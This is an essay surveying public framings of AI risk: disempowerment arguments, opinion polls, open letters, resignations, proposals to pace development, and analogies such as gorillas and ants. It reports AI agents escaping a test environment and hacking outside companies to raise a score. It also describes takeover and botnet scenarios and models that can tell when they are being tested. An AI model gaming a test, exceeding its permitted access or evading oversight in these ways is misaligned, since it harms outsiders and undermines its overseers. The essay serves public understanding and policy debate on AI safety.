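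In these texts, "replace" can mean that a machine takes a worker's job or that one species supplants another, and a reader may take it either way. The landing page of *Keep the Future Human* also makes a stronger claim than the academic paper by Kulveit and colleagues. They write that disempowerment could happen and that people can still prevent it, while the landing page states that unchecked development will "almost inevitably" lead to human replacement. "Unchecked" is an important condition, since the whole essay is a proposal for checks, but it is less prominent than "inevitably".

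Aguirre's remedy also does not fully address the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Closing the gates would stop superintelligence and keep people in work that needs general ability and independence. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could displace people through many small improvements, without any sudden leap. A set of obedient, specialised tools might still do most of an office's work, and Aguirre wants to leave room for an enormous industry making such tools.

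Duvenaud made the argument in *The Guardian*, whose website used the headline "Better at everything: how AI could make human beings irrelevant", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* The headline in the printed weekly edition was different. In *Will AI make us obsolete?*, Duvenaud (2025) presents obsolescence as a way of losing control, writing that AI laboratories have teams working on rogue AI, but that there is "a more mundane way we could lose control of civilisation".

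### Could people keep their place?

Voters could demand a share of the new wealth. After counting the extra tax, keeping the schools and clinics in the invented country would cost 7 billion a year, less than 5% of revenue. Democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, paying everyone a regular income, known as a universal basic income, would solve the economic problem by making people more dependent on the state while the state needed them less. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and cooperative, but one that pays them an income can threaten to withhold it. Duvenaud adds that people living on a universal basic income might become full-time activists, because they could get ahead only by persuading the government to pay their group more. Governments might then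 want to limit their influence. Drago and Laine expect that a country that taxed its AI firms to support everyone could fall behind countries that did not.

The argument about falling behind holds only if countries are racing. Without a race, a very rich state could easily be generous. Pensioners are a weaker counterexample than they seem, because today's workers expect to become pensioners and the state still needs those workers. The outcome may be decided by how quickly AI is adopted. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take decades to adopt new technology, voters would have a long time to secure their rights while their work still gave them leverage.

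Another reply to the warning is that people will always want other people. For example, most parents would prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine answer that parents may want human teachers, but nobody will have an incentive to pay for the schools. This assumes that redistribution has already failed, because parents with money could pay the teachers themselves, and the teachers could spend their wages on other human services. Duvenaud answers instead that the preference for humans will fade where mistakes are serious. Once machines operate more safely, he says, choosing a human surgeon will look as irresponsible as letting a child do the surgery.

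Economists have a more general reason to expect people to keep working. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in what it does relatively well. AI systems could therefore leave people the tasks at which they are least inferior to AI. Duvenaud accepts the theory but points out that hiring people has costs of its own. He says that employers don't want 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, and that machine-run businesses might find adults just as unreliable.

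The theory also does not establish whether the wage would be enough to live on. Suppose an AI system does in one minute what a person does in a day, and a minute of its time costs five cents. No employer would pay the person more than five cents for the day. If chips and electricity were so scarce that the minute cost $200, the person could earn a good living. So the disagreement is partly about how cheap AI will get, which depends on the supply of chips and electricity as much as on how intelligent the systems are.

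People who own shares in AI firms might not need wages. Duvenaud pointed out to Wiblin that the English aristocracy had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He pictures human owners as a "useless head of state" in a machine economy they don't understand. But he conceded that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not keep collecting some small rent forever. That milder outcome would resemble the fate of the aristocrats, who lost their dominance but mostly remained comfortable, though people who own no shares would not have that comfort.

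In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects to the whole picture of slow decline, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues count only the processes that make things worse and treat people as onlookers. People have organised against technologies that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did so in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects more of this, perhaps with a resistance movement opposing a bloc of people whose income depends on AI. Countries would also take different paths, and the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, might cope better than the United States.

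*Gradual Disempowerment* briefly discusses resistance, arguing that AI would help states suppress it. That argument is weakest in the early years, when states still need human police and companies still need human staff. People would have to act then, before most of them had lost anything. Jedlička's examples also show that resistance can fail, and he grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. His objection is therefore strong against the claim that people would slide smoothly into irrelevance, but weaker against the claim that they might resist and lose. He also points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If he is right, public warnings about insignificance could help prevent it by provoking resistance early.

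Duvenaud finds most hope in AI systems that serve their users faithfully, which could warn people that they are losing influence and help them organise. But he doubts that governments would allow everyone an AI system that could plan an effective protest against them, and good advice does not always help people coordinate, as the lead-up to many wars has shown.

### Losing work, skill or a say

People who hear that AI may make humans insignificant could think of losing their jobs, their skills or sense of purpose, or their influence over decisions. Pollsters have asked Americans about something close to each of these, but rarely about the full argument.

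The largest survey to cover work comes from Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked those that concerned them personally and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Job loss ranked first nationally, at 64%, and in every state. That figure counts everyone who chose one of the top four points on the scale, including people who were only somewhat worried. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI at all. People can worry about job loss without accepting the argument that humans become insignificant, since they may expect to find another job or to vote for better unemployment benefits.

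The second most common worry, at 56%, was cognitive dependency, which Anthropic describes as AI leaving people unable to think for themselves. Most of these respondents seem to fear future dependency rather than describe their own. Only about a fifth of them said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those not worried about dependency. Perhaps people who already rely on AI find it too useful to worry about, or perhaps worried people avoid it. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The survey also covers only thinking, which is just part of what gives people a sense of purpose.

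A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey comes closer to the question of what makes people distinctive. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults online between 7 and 16 October 2025 how far they agreed that using AI in science and technology will "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". Of these, 64.4% agreed at least somewhat, including 20.8% who agreed strongly, and 18.6% disagreed.

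This result shows unease about a blurred boundary, but it does not show that people expect to become insignificant. Respondents could equally have been thinking of fake videos or essays written by chatbots as of human worth. They had also read in an introduction that some AI technologies "can replace humans for many tasks". And 65.9% agreed that AI will "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", slightly more than agreed with the worrying statement, so many people must have agreed with both. Campaigners may be drawing on the same unease when the phrase "AI is dehumanizing" does comparatively well in message tests.

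The evidence about losing a say in decisions is more direct. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an online survey of 5,154 American adults conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026. The researchers asked about decisions such as whom to hire, who gets a loan, a college place or parole, and which patients to treat first. Fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make these decisions unsupervised, and 45% to 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involvement at all. The sample was not random, but the researchers weighted it to match the population, and sampling alone is unlikely to explain a margin this wide.

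These questions concern decisions that affect one person at a time, not who should direct the economy or the state, where Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the most control. In the same survey, 31% of employed adults said that their job requires them to use AI. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, says that people adopt AI because it is useful, convenient "or expected of us". *Gradual Disempowerment* relies on this kind of pressure in its argument, although using a required tool is far from handing over a decision.

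### Whose control?

When campaigners talk about losing control, they usually mean that humanity could no longer correct or stop AI systems. Many listeners seem to have a more immediate concern in mind. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, a pollster's July 2026 post published by the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that voters asked to compare the two lean towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control. It gives no percentages for this question. According to the post, workers connect the two worries because they wonder how much control they will have over what they do and produce. Business leaders connect them differently, with 86% in the pollster's research agreeing that full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models they use should be a priority for their business.

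A nurse whose hospital uses AI to set her shifts has lost some control over her working life, but humans still control the system, because the hospital's managers can change it or switch it off. Making it follow their instructions more reliably would help the managers and might leave her worse off. If a campaigner who wants a treaty on superintelligence tells her that AI is getting out of control, she may fully agree but want a better union contract instead.

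Some people may not see how AI could escape control in the campaigners' sense. In the Wisconsin survey, 41.5% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and about 33% disagreed. For anyone who believes that, the only question is which humans give the instructions. In a 2026 AP-NORC poll, roughly 8 in 10 Americans said the government should keep AI under human control. That group may therefore include both people who want a safeguard against superintelligence and people who want a person, rather than a program, to read their loan application.

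The two groups could still support some of the same laws. Kulveit and colleagues propose compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, among other remedies, and most of the Rutgers respondents want at least that much. But Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mainly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around them the more money they could make by handing decisions to AI.

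## Open letters, books and resignations as public warnings

Campaigners, researchers and company heads have put both arguments to the public in open letters, a scenario, a book, essays and resignation posts. Seven texts from 2023 to 2026 show how the harms described, the culprits named and the remedies proposed have changed.

The earliest of these warnings, the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for a six-month pause. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety presented its one-sentence statement on extinction in *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which an American company and a Chinese rival race to superintelligence. That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October, the Future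 of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), whose signatories demand a prohibition. Employees of the leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and that September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, echoed its title in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

The table sorts them by Entman's elements of a frame.

| Text | Who addresses whom | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
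|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Campaigners and researchers to AI laboratories and governments | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement, loss of control | An "out-of-control race" between laboratories | Unelected technology leaders should not decide this | A pause of at least six months |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Scientists and company heads to the world | Extinction | "AI" | Neglect would be like neglecting pandemics or nuclear war | Priority, but no measure |
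| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Forecasters to policymakers and general readers | Extinction, or rule by a few | A race with China, and AI that does AI research | Mostly left to the reader | None recommended, though one ending shows a slowdown |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Two researchers to general readers | Extinction | Methods that nobody understands well enough | Good intentions do not excuse the builder | An international ban |
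| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A broad coalition to governments | A list running from obsolescence to extinction | Companies that aim to build superintelligence | They lack public consent | Prohibition until two conditions hold |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI company employees to the US government | "Emerging risks" | Automated AI development under competitive pressure | Hardly any blame | Tools for slowing down, in case they are needed |
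| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | A company head to his industry and to governments | Loss of control, misuse, economic disruption | AI that speeds up AI research, and a commercial race | Building too fast is reckless, but so is leaving AI to authoritarian powers | Outside evaluators, industry limits, global coordination |

### Who signs, and what they sign

Eminent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the pause letter, but hardly any heads of AI companies did. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* names Elon Musk as the exception. Two months later, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed the sentence on extinction. That warning was graver, so severity is unlikely to have kept them from signing the letter in March. The obvious difference is that the letter would have stopped their most advanced work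 for six months, while the sentence required nothing specific of them.

The organisers gave a different reason for the brevity in their preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) describes as more than twice as long as the statement. They said that people find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that a succinct text would help them. Both explanations can be true. Signatories have to accept every clause, so cutting one removes a reason to refuse. Proposing a remedy also gives critics something to attack or misread. Nine days after publishing the pause letter, the institute had to explain in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that it was not proposing to ban all AI research.

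The 2025 statement helps to tell the two explanations apart. It was almost as short but asked for a prohibition, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign it, so brevity alone was evidently not enough to persuade them.

Company leaders again signed an open letter in July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* lists Amodei and several Anthropic co-founders among the signatories, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* quotes the employees' request that Washington "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause.

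In this letter, the employees proposed part of a remedy but described the harm loosely, whereas the one-sentence statement of 2023 named a harm and no remedy. In the passage that Reece (2026) quotes, the employees write that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks". Readers can take "emerging risks" to mean job losses or human extinction.

Heads of the leading companies signed the two joint texts that required no immediate change from their own businesses, but not the two that did. Four texts are a small sample, and the executives may have thought a pause in 2023 was pointless, as Amodei now says he did. Still, the pattern is a reason to check what a text requires of its signatories before treating a signature as a concession.

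Company heads had joined the public warnings by May 2023, so the warnings did not simply pass from outside critics to insiders. The new development in 2026 was that more than a thousand of their employees joined them, some of whom criticised their own companies.

### What a list of names can show

The pause letter collected 31,810 signatures. The *Statement on Superintelligence* had almost 65,000 soon after its release, according to the Future of Life Institute, including those of eight Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed it, and so did Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. The list is persuasive because these people agree about so little else, but they may have different dangers in mind. The statement's preamble lists several, so one person can sign to protect jobs, another out of fear of extinction, and a third because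 of what Prince Harry, also a signatory, said about humanity.

*Pacing the Frontier* had far fewer names, but its signatories could see the work from inside the companies. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026) gives 1,134 signatories on the first day, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. They might have feared for their careers or only valued their privacy. Five days later Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories. The total is hard to interpret because nobody outside the companies knows how many employees read the letter and decided not to sign.

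Even named signatures need checking. Newton reported in *Why the AI industry could stand to slow down a little* that some people on the 2023 letter's list of signatories had never signed it. The false names did not affect the letter's reasoning, but they made the list less reliable as evidence of who agreed with it.

### Extinction, obsolescence and lost freedom

The range of harms named in public warnings about AI narrowed in 2023 and later widened again. The pause letter of March 2023 contained four questions, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, and loss of control. The one-sentence statement published that May warned only of extinction. The later *Statement on Superintelligence* has a longer list, which begins with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", goes on to losses of freedom, civil liberties and dignity, and ends with extinction.

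In the text that the Future of Life Institute published, they also set two conditions for lifting the prohibition: broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". Scientists could satisfy the first by solving the control problem. The second would still give people a say over a perfectly obedient system that made their work worthless, so it is the only remedy in the table that directly addresses insignificance. The statement does not specify who would measure scientific consensus or public buy-in, even though the prohibition might last decades.

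Company insiders have not joined campaigners in warning that AI will make people obsolete. Amodei lists three dangers: loss of control, misuse by criminals and terrorists, and "serious economic disruption". Disruption, unlike obsolescence, is something people usually recover from. A company that sells AI to employers can more easily promise to keep its product under control than promise that the product won't replace anyone.

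*AI 2027* covers both the claim that AI will escape human control and the claim that it will make humans insignificant, because it has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and the AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep the systems obedient, and a small committee ends up holding enormous power. The authors say they don't recommend the second ending either.

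A scenario lets readers picture dates, meetings and people making plausible mistakes. It can also expose gaps in an argument, because the writer has to decide, month by month, how the AI systems get their chips and who lets them. But adding detail makes a story easier to believe and less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 35% chance. Readers who find every step convincing may put the chance much closer to 90%.

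*AI 2027* has a date in its title, so anyone who remembers only the title will judge the authors by what happens in that year, even though forecasters ought to revise their dates when the evidence changes. In November 2026 the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). "After all" implies that he had come to expect it later.

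Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which researchers at Harvard have tested on an audience, summarizes its argument in its title, but the title leaves out an important condition. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI said that superintelligence would go catastrophically wrong if people built it "with our current methods and our current understanding". The book includes the same condition. Someone who has seen only the cover would think Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem insoluble, but the condition allows that a later generation could build such a system safely.

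The title also answers the argument for racing, since "anyone" includes one's own side. In the invented game from earlier, if disaster is certain when either player races, a player should pause as long as the other is more than 10% likely to pause. When the risk of disaster was 20%, that threshold was 50%. People who are nearly certain of disaster therefore need very little trust to pause, which may be why MIRI can contemplate an agreement with China that others consider hopeless. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, discussed such an agreement, chip tracking and inspections on the podcast Clearer Thinking. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, however, the title is false, and pausing requires much more trust.

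### The incidents of 2026

Until 2026, most of these texts warned about systems that did not exist yet. In July that year, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had left a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents had broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

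The agents behaved somewhat like Wiener's military machine, which wins on points while sacrificing its own country's interests. Nobody had asked them to attack those companies, but attacking served their goal. This is much better evidence for the control claim than Wiener's checkers programs, because the agents affected outsiders who hadn't agreed to take part. It is weaker evidence for a takeover, because the agents were pursuing a test score, not power over people. Amodei also acknowledges that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

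He nevertheless gives the incident as one of two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development, the other being that AI now speeds up the building of AI. He argues that a more capable swarm of agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

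This forecast assumes that capabilities keep growing fast while the agents' aims stay as badly wrong as they were in July. Some evidence about the speed comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. It concluded in November that development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones adds that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so few outsiders can judge it. Companies now have strong reasons to correct the agents' aims, and Amodei's plan is meant to give them time to do it. His forecast is best read as a warning about what happens if they fail.

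Other speakers drew different lessons from the same events. The sponsors of three state laws on AI safety called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published. They warned of damage to digital infrastructure and essential systems, not extinction. Altman said that society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities, which leaves part of the work to everyone else. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, discussed in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026), published an analysis headlined "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations". Readers would probably think of a new kind of society if they learned of the incident from Patel's analysis, and of a power cut if they learned of it from the legislators' statement.

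In the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto considers it irrelevant whether the hacks came from uncontrollable technology or from "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". The cause may not affect whether people are worried, but it does affect the remedy. If OpenAI's engineers left a gap in security, closing such gaps would help a lot, and a company could do that without slowing anything down. If they took reasonable care and the agents got out anyway, stronger security would help only until the next generation of agents. The incident probably involved some of both, so a security engineer and a campaigner for a ban can each cite it honestly.

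### What a resignation adds

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training models, there and at OpenAI. In a post on X he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views. According to another Fortune report, researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but most had left OpenAI and few had come from Anthropic.

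Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Signing an open letter takes a few seconds, but Coxon gave up a great deal of money, which is good evidence that he is sincere and removes one motive for exaggerating. It is much weaker evidence that he is right, since people have given up more for mistaken beliefs. Resignations are also a selective sample, because researchers who think the danger is small have no reason to resign over it and no warning to post.

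His account of the two companies may be more informative than his forecast. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, he said that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake. He said that people at Anthropic have, but that its leaders expect rivals to show no restraint and so feel they must get there first. A player in the earlier game who is sure the other will race reasons the same way. Coxon concluded that a private firm should not take that risk, a view similar to the pause letter's complaint about unelected technology leaders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he also asked his former colleagues to rethink their work, so he was addressing them as well as the public.

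A reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, drew much more attention to the story. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Some readers saw his reply as a blunder and others as marketing before the company's stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

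Many retellings also omitted the part of the reply, reported by NDTV, in which Hubinger said he considers the risk from present models low and is worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. Coxon's deadline is the end of the 2020s, while Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) merged the two periods in its opening line, in which three Anthropic researchers warn that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Someone who hears "10%" and "this decade" together gets a more alarming forecast than Hubinger gave.

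Still, the effect was quick. Thompson describes the news reaching the top of the *Wall Street Journal*'s homepage and dozens of politicians calling for new rules. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) credits the combination of the hack, the resignation and the insiders' estimates with bringing the subject into the national conversation. Because all three came within two months, nobody can say how much the resignation would have achieved by itself.

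More insiders spoke during the autumn, most of them without resigning. In November, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, released interviews with lab employees. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* summarises an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Several employees feared executives would choose profit over safety, and one researcher said models smarter than people would be able to trick them. Anonymous sources can say things they would be sacked for saying openly, but readers can't judge their expertise.

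Anthropic also listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the entry shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the risk worth disclosing, but it gives little indication of how likely they thought it was.

The most alarming statement came from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself. He saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. Mother Jones calls this an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom expect such risks to be a few years away. It also notes that their community is small and that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose own warning appears beside his. Estimates from people in such close contact may all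 be right, but they can't be treated as independent.

### From a pause to a negotiated pace

In October, Marketplace visited a picnic in San Francisco, held between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, where the guests all felt the problem was urgent but disagreed about the remedy. One thought better cybersecurity would solve much of it, although she also supported international cooperation to slow the AI race. Another had protested outside OpenAI for more than a month and wanted advanced AI development to stop completely. A third wanted the companies treated like "people who are managing dangerous animals", with heavy regulation and liability for harm.

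Amodei's proposed remedies became much stricter during 2026. Earlier in the year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had advised governments to intervene "as surgically as possible". By the middle of the year, according to The Decoder, he wanted compulsory tests by outside experts and an agency that could block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. In September he called for slower progress, and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

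Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In the September essay he writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. He argues that the models of that period could not act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That may be right about laboratory research, but the pause letter also called for the companies to spend those months agreeing on safety protocols, audited by independent experts. Amodei's first step, three years later, is to let independent evaluators into the companies. Everyone would have more practice at this by now if the companies had started in 2023.

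Calls to "pace" AI development are easier to agree with than calls to "pause" it, but compliance is harder to check. A company that has promised to stop training models above a certain size has either stopped or not, and the pause letter called for a pause that was "public and verifiable". Amodei proposes slowing improvement in what AI can do, although "progress will still seem fast". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the idea but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

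Musk's version would do little about the danger that Amodei describes. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test inside the company, and delaying their sale would not have prevented it. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning wrote a paper on the intelligence explosion with Geoffrey Hinton and scientists from the leading labs. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, they warn that companies often run models internally without the safeguards they apply for customers. If companies kept improving such models without releasing them, progress would look slower to the public while the risk grew.

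The evaluators are the most concrete part of the plan. Outsiders with an employee's access could tell each company whether its rivals were keeping their word, which could create the trust that players in the earlier game lacked. The evaluators would have to be careful about what else they reveal, because news of a rival's progress can increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's report, saying the evidence could have helped competitors speed up their AI research. Unfortunately, such redactions mean the public has to trust the company about what the evaluators came to check.

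Governments have been less receptive than rival companies. Trump refused to slow down, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development", according to Alberto. Amodei had made that reply easy. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, but he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and he supports restrictions on exports to China. Each position is defensible, but by holding them all he is asking Beijing to trust someone who describes its success as a catastrophe. That makes a mutual pause harder to reach, as it did in the earlier game.

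By December some of the sharpest criticism was coming from people who share Amodei's fears. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei hopes a responsible leading company will get the others to adopt its standards, but Mowshowitz answers that its lead also makes them race faster towards superintelligence. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, looks at a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under it, the government could halt the training of a model only by proving an imminent risk to a single court in Washington, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin is not sure that a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would meet that standard. Hubinger's published estimate, which covers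 a decade and concerns systems that don't exist yet, would presumably be even less likely to meet it.

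## Comparisons, probabilities and science fiction

Few of the people who heard about Hubinger's 10% figure will read a draft bill or an evaluator's report. They are more likely to remember a comparison with gorillas or an anthill, or a film about killer robots. Comparisons and film references save a speaker a lot of explaining, but each adds its own assumptions, and critics often attack those assumptions instead of the argument.

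### Gorillas, chickens and ants

Stuart Russell gave the best-known comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He points out that gorillas' forebears accidentally gave rise to the human line roughly 10 million years ago, and he asks how gorillas feel about that now. Campanella (2024), retelling this "gorilla problem" for Project Syndicate, adds that gorillas and people still share almost 98% of their genes. The comparison makes it obvious that people can ruin another species without hating it. Gorillas are endangered largely because people hunt them and clear their forests, which gorillas cannot prevent.

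Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told reporters in 2024 that people have no experience of living with things smarter than themselves. On a podcast the next year, he said that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you are not the most intelligent species should "ask a chicken". People breed chickens in enormous numbers because they are useful, so this comparison suggests that AI would exploit humans, whereas the gorilla comparison suggests that humans would be in its way. The horse would better illustrate the claim that humans become insignificant, because its numbers collapsed after tractors and cars took over its work.

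In a 2015 online question session, Stephen Hawking compared people facing advanced AI to ants. He wrote that the reader is probably not "an evil ant-hater" but would still flood an anthill if in charge of a hydroelectric project. Elon Musk later told the story with a road instead of a dam. This comparison leaves the least room for malice, and it conveys Wiener's point that a machine can do terrible damage as a side effect of its goal. It assumes that AI systems would have as little reason to consider people as builders have to consider ants. But builders sometimes do have to consider small animals. In England, the great crested newt can delay a housing estate because people who value newts passed a law to protect them. The newts didn't have to outwit anyone, so the comparison depends on what the stronger party values as well as how clever it is.

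Rendall and colleagues compared people controlling a superintelligence to small children controlling an adult, and Hinton has similarly said that people will be the three-year-olds. Ajeya Cotra gave a fuller version in 2021, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to help, others want to please the child whatever the consequences, and others have their own plans, but all behave well in the interview. The story shows more clearly than a technical description would why passing a test may prove little. The analogy fails because the child's applicants are already adults, whereas developers train their AI systems, can test thousands of copies and can partly inspect their inner workings.

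Adults also usually look after children. Hinton has said that a baby and its mother are about the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and in 2025 he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. People can therefore use the comparison to argue for a research programme as easily as to raise alarm.

People on both sides also share Aguirre's description of AI as a new species. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called AI "a new digital species" in a mostly hopeful talk in 2024. The phrase implies that AI systems form one population with a shared interest in surviving. In their essay for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this view, especially the idea that AI is an agent that determines its own future. At present, companies decide how many copies of a model to run and when to retire it. A defender of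 the phrase could reply, as Butler might have, that companies keep the most useful models and drop the rest, which works rather like natural selection. Even then, the competitors are companies, and calling AI a species obscures their role.

### Testing the gorilla comparison

Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times, objects to the belief that there is a single scale of intelligence, with humans near the top and AI climbing towards them. Steven Pinker has long made a similar objection, and *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) addresses his arguments on AI risk at length. The objection is fair against anyone who presents intelligence as a single scale, but the comparison with gorillas doesn't depend on one. Gorillas are stronger than people and far better at living in a forest. People still came to dominate them because they were better at a few things that mattered more, such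 as planning and cooperating in large groups.

A more serious difference is that gorillas did not design humans. Natural selection favoured early humans who survived and had children, whether or not this was good for gorillas. If gorillas had bred humans over many generations to help them, their situation would look much less hopeless. AI developers choose the training data, decide what to reward and can discard a system they dislike. They can also see the danger coming and argue about it, which gorillas could not do.

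The usual reply is that designing a system may not help much if its designers don't understand it. A bridge engineer knows what each part of the bridge is for. The developers of today's leading AI systems instead design a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody fully understands the result. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence also supports this reply.

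But people have succeeded without understanding before. They bred docile dogs from wolves thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. This worked because breeders could see which animals bit and stop breeding from them, and because no dog was clever enough to hide its temper until it was fully grown. AI systems can sometimes tell when somebody is testing them, which makes selection less reliable. So being the designer gives people an advantage for as long as they can notice failures and correct them, and the comparison with gorillas doesn't show how long that will be.

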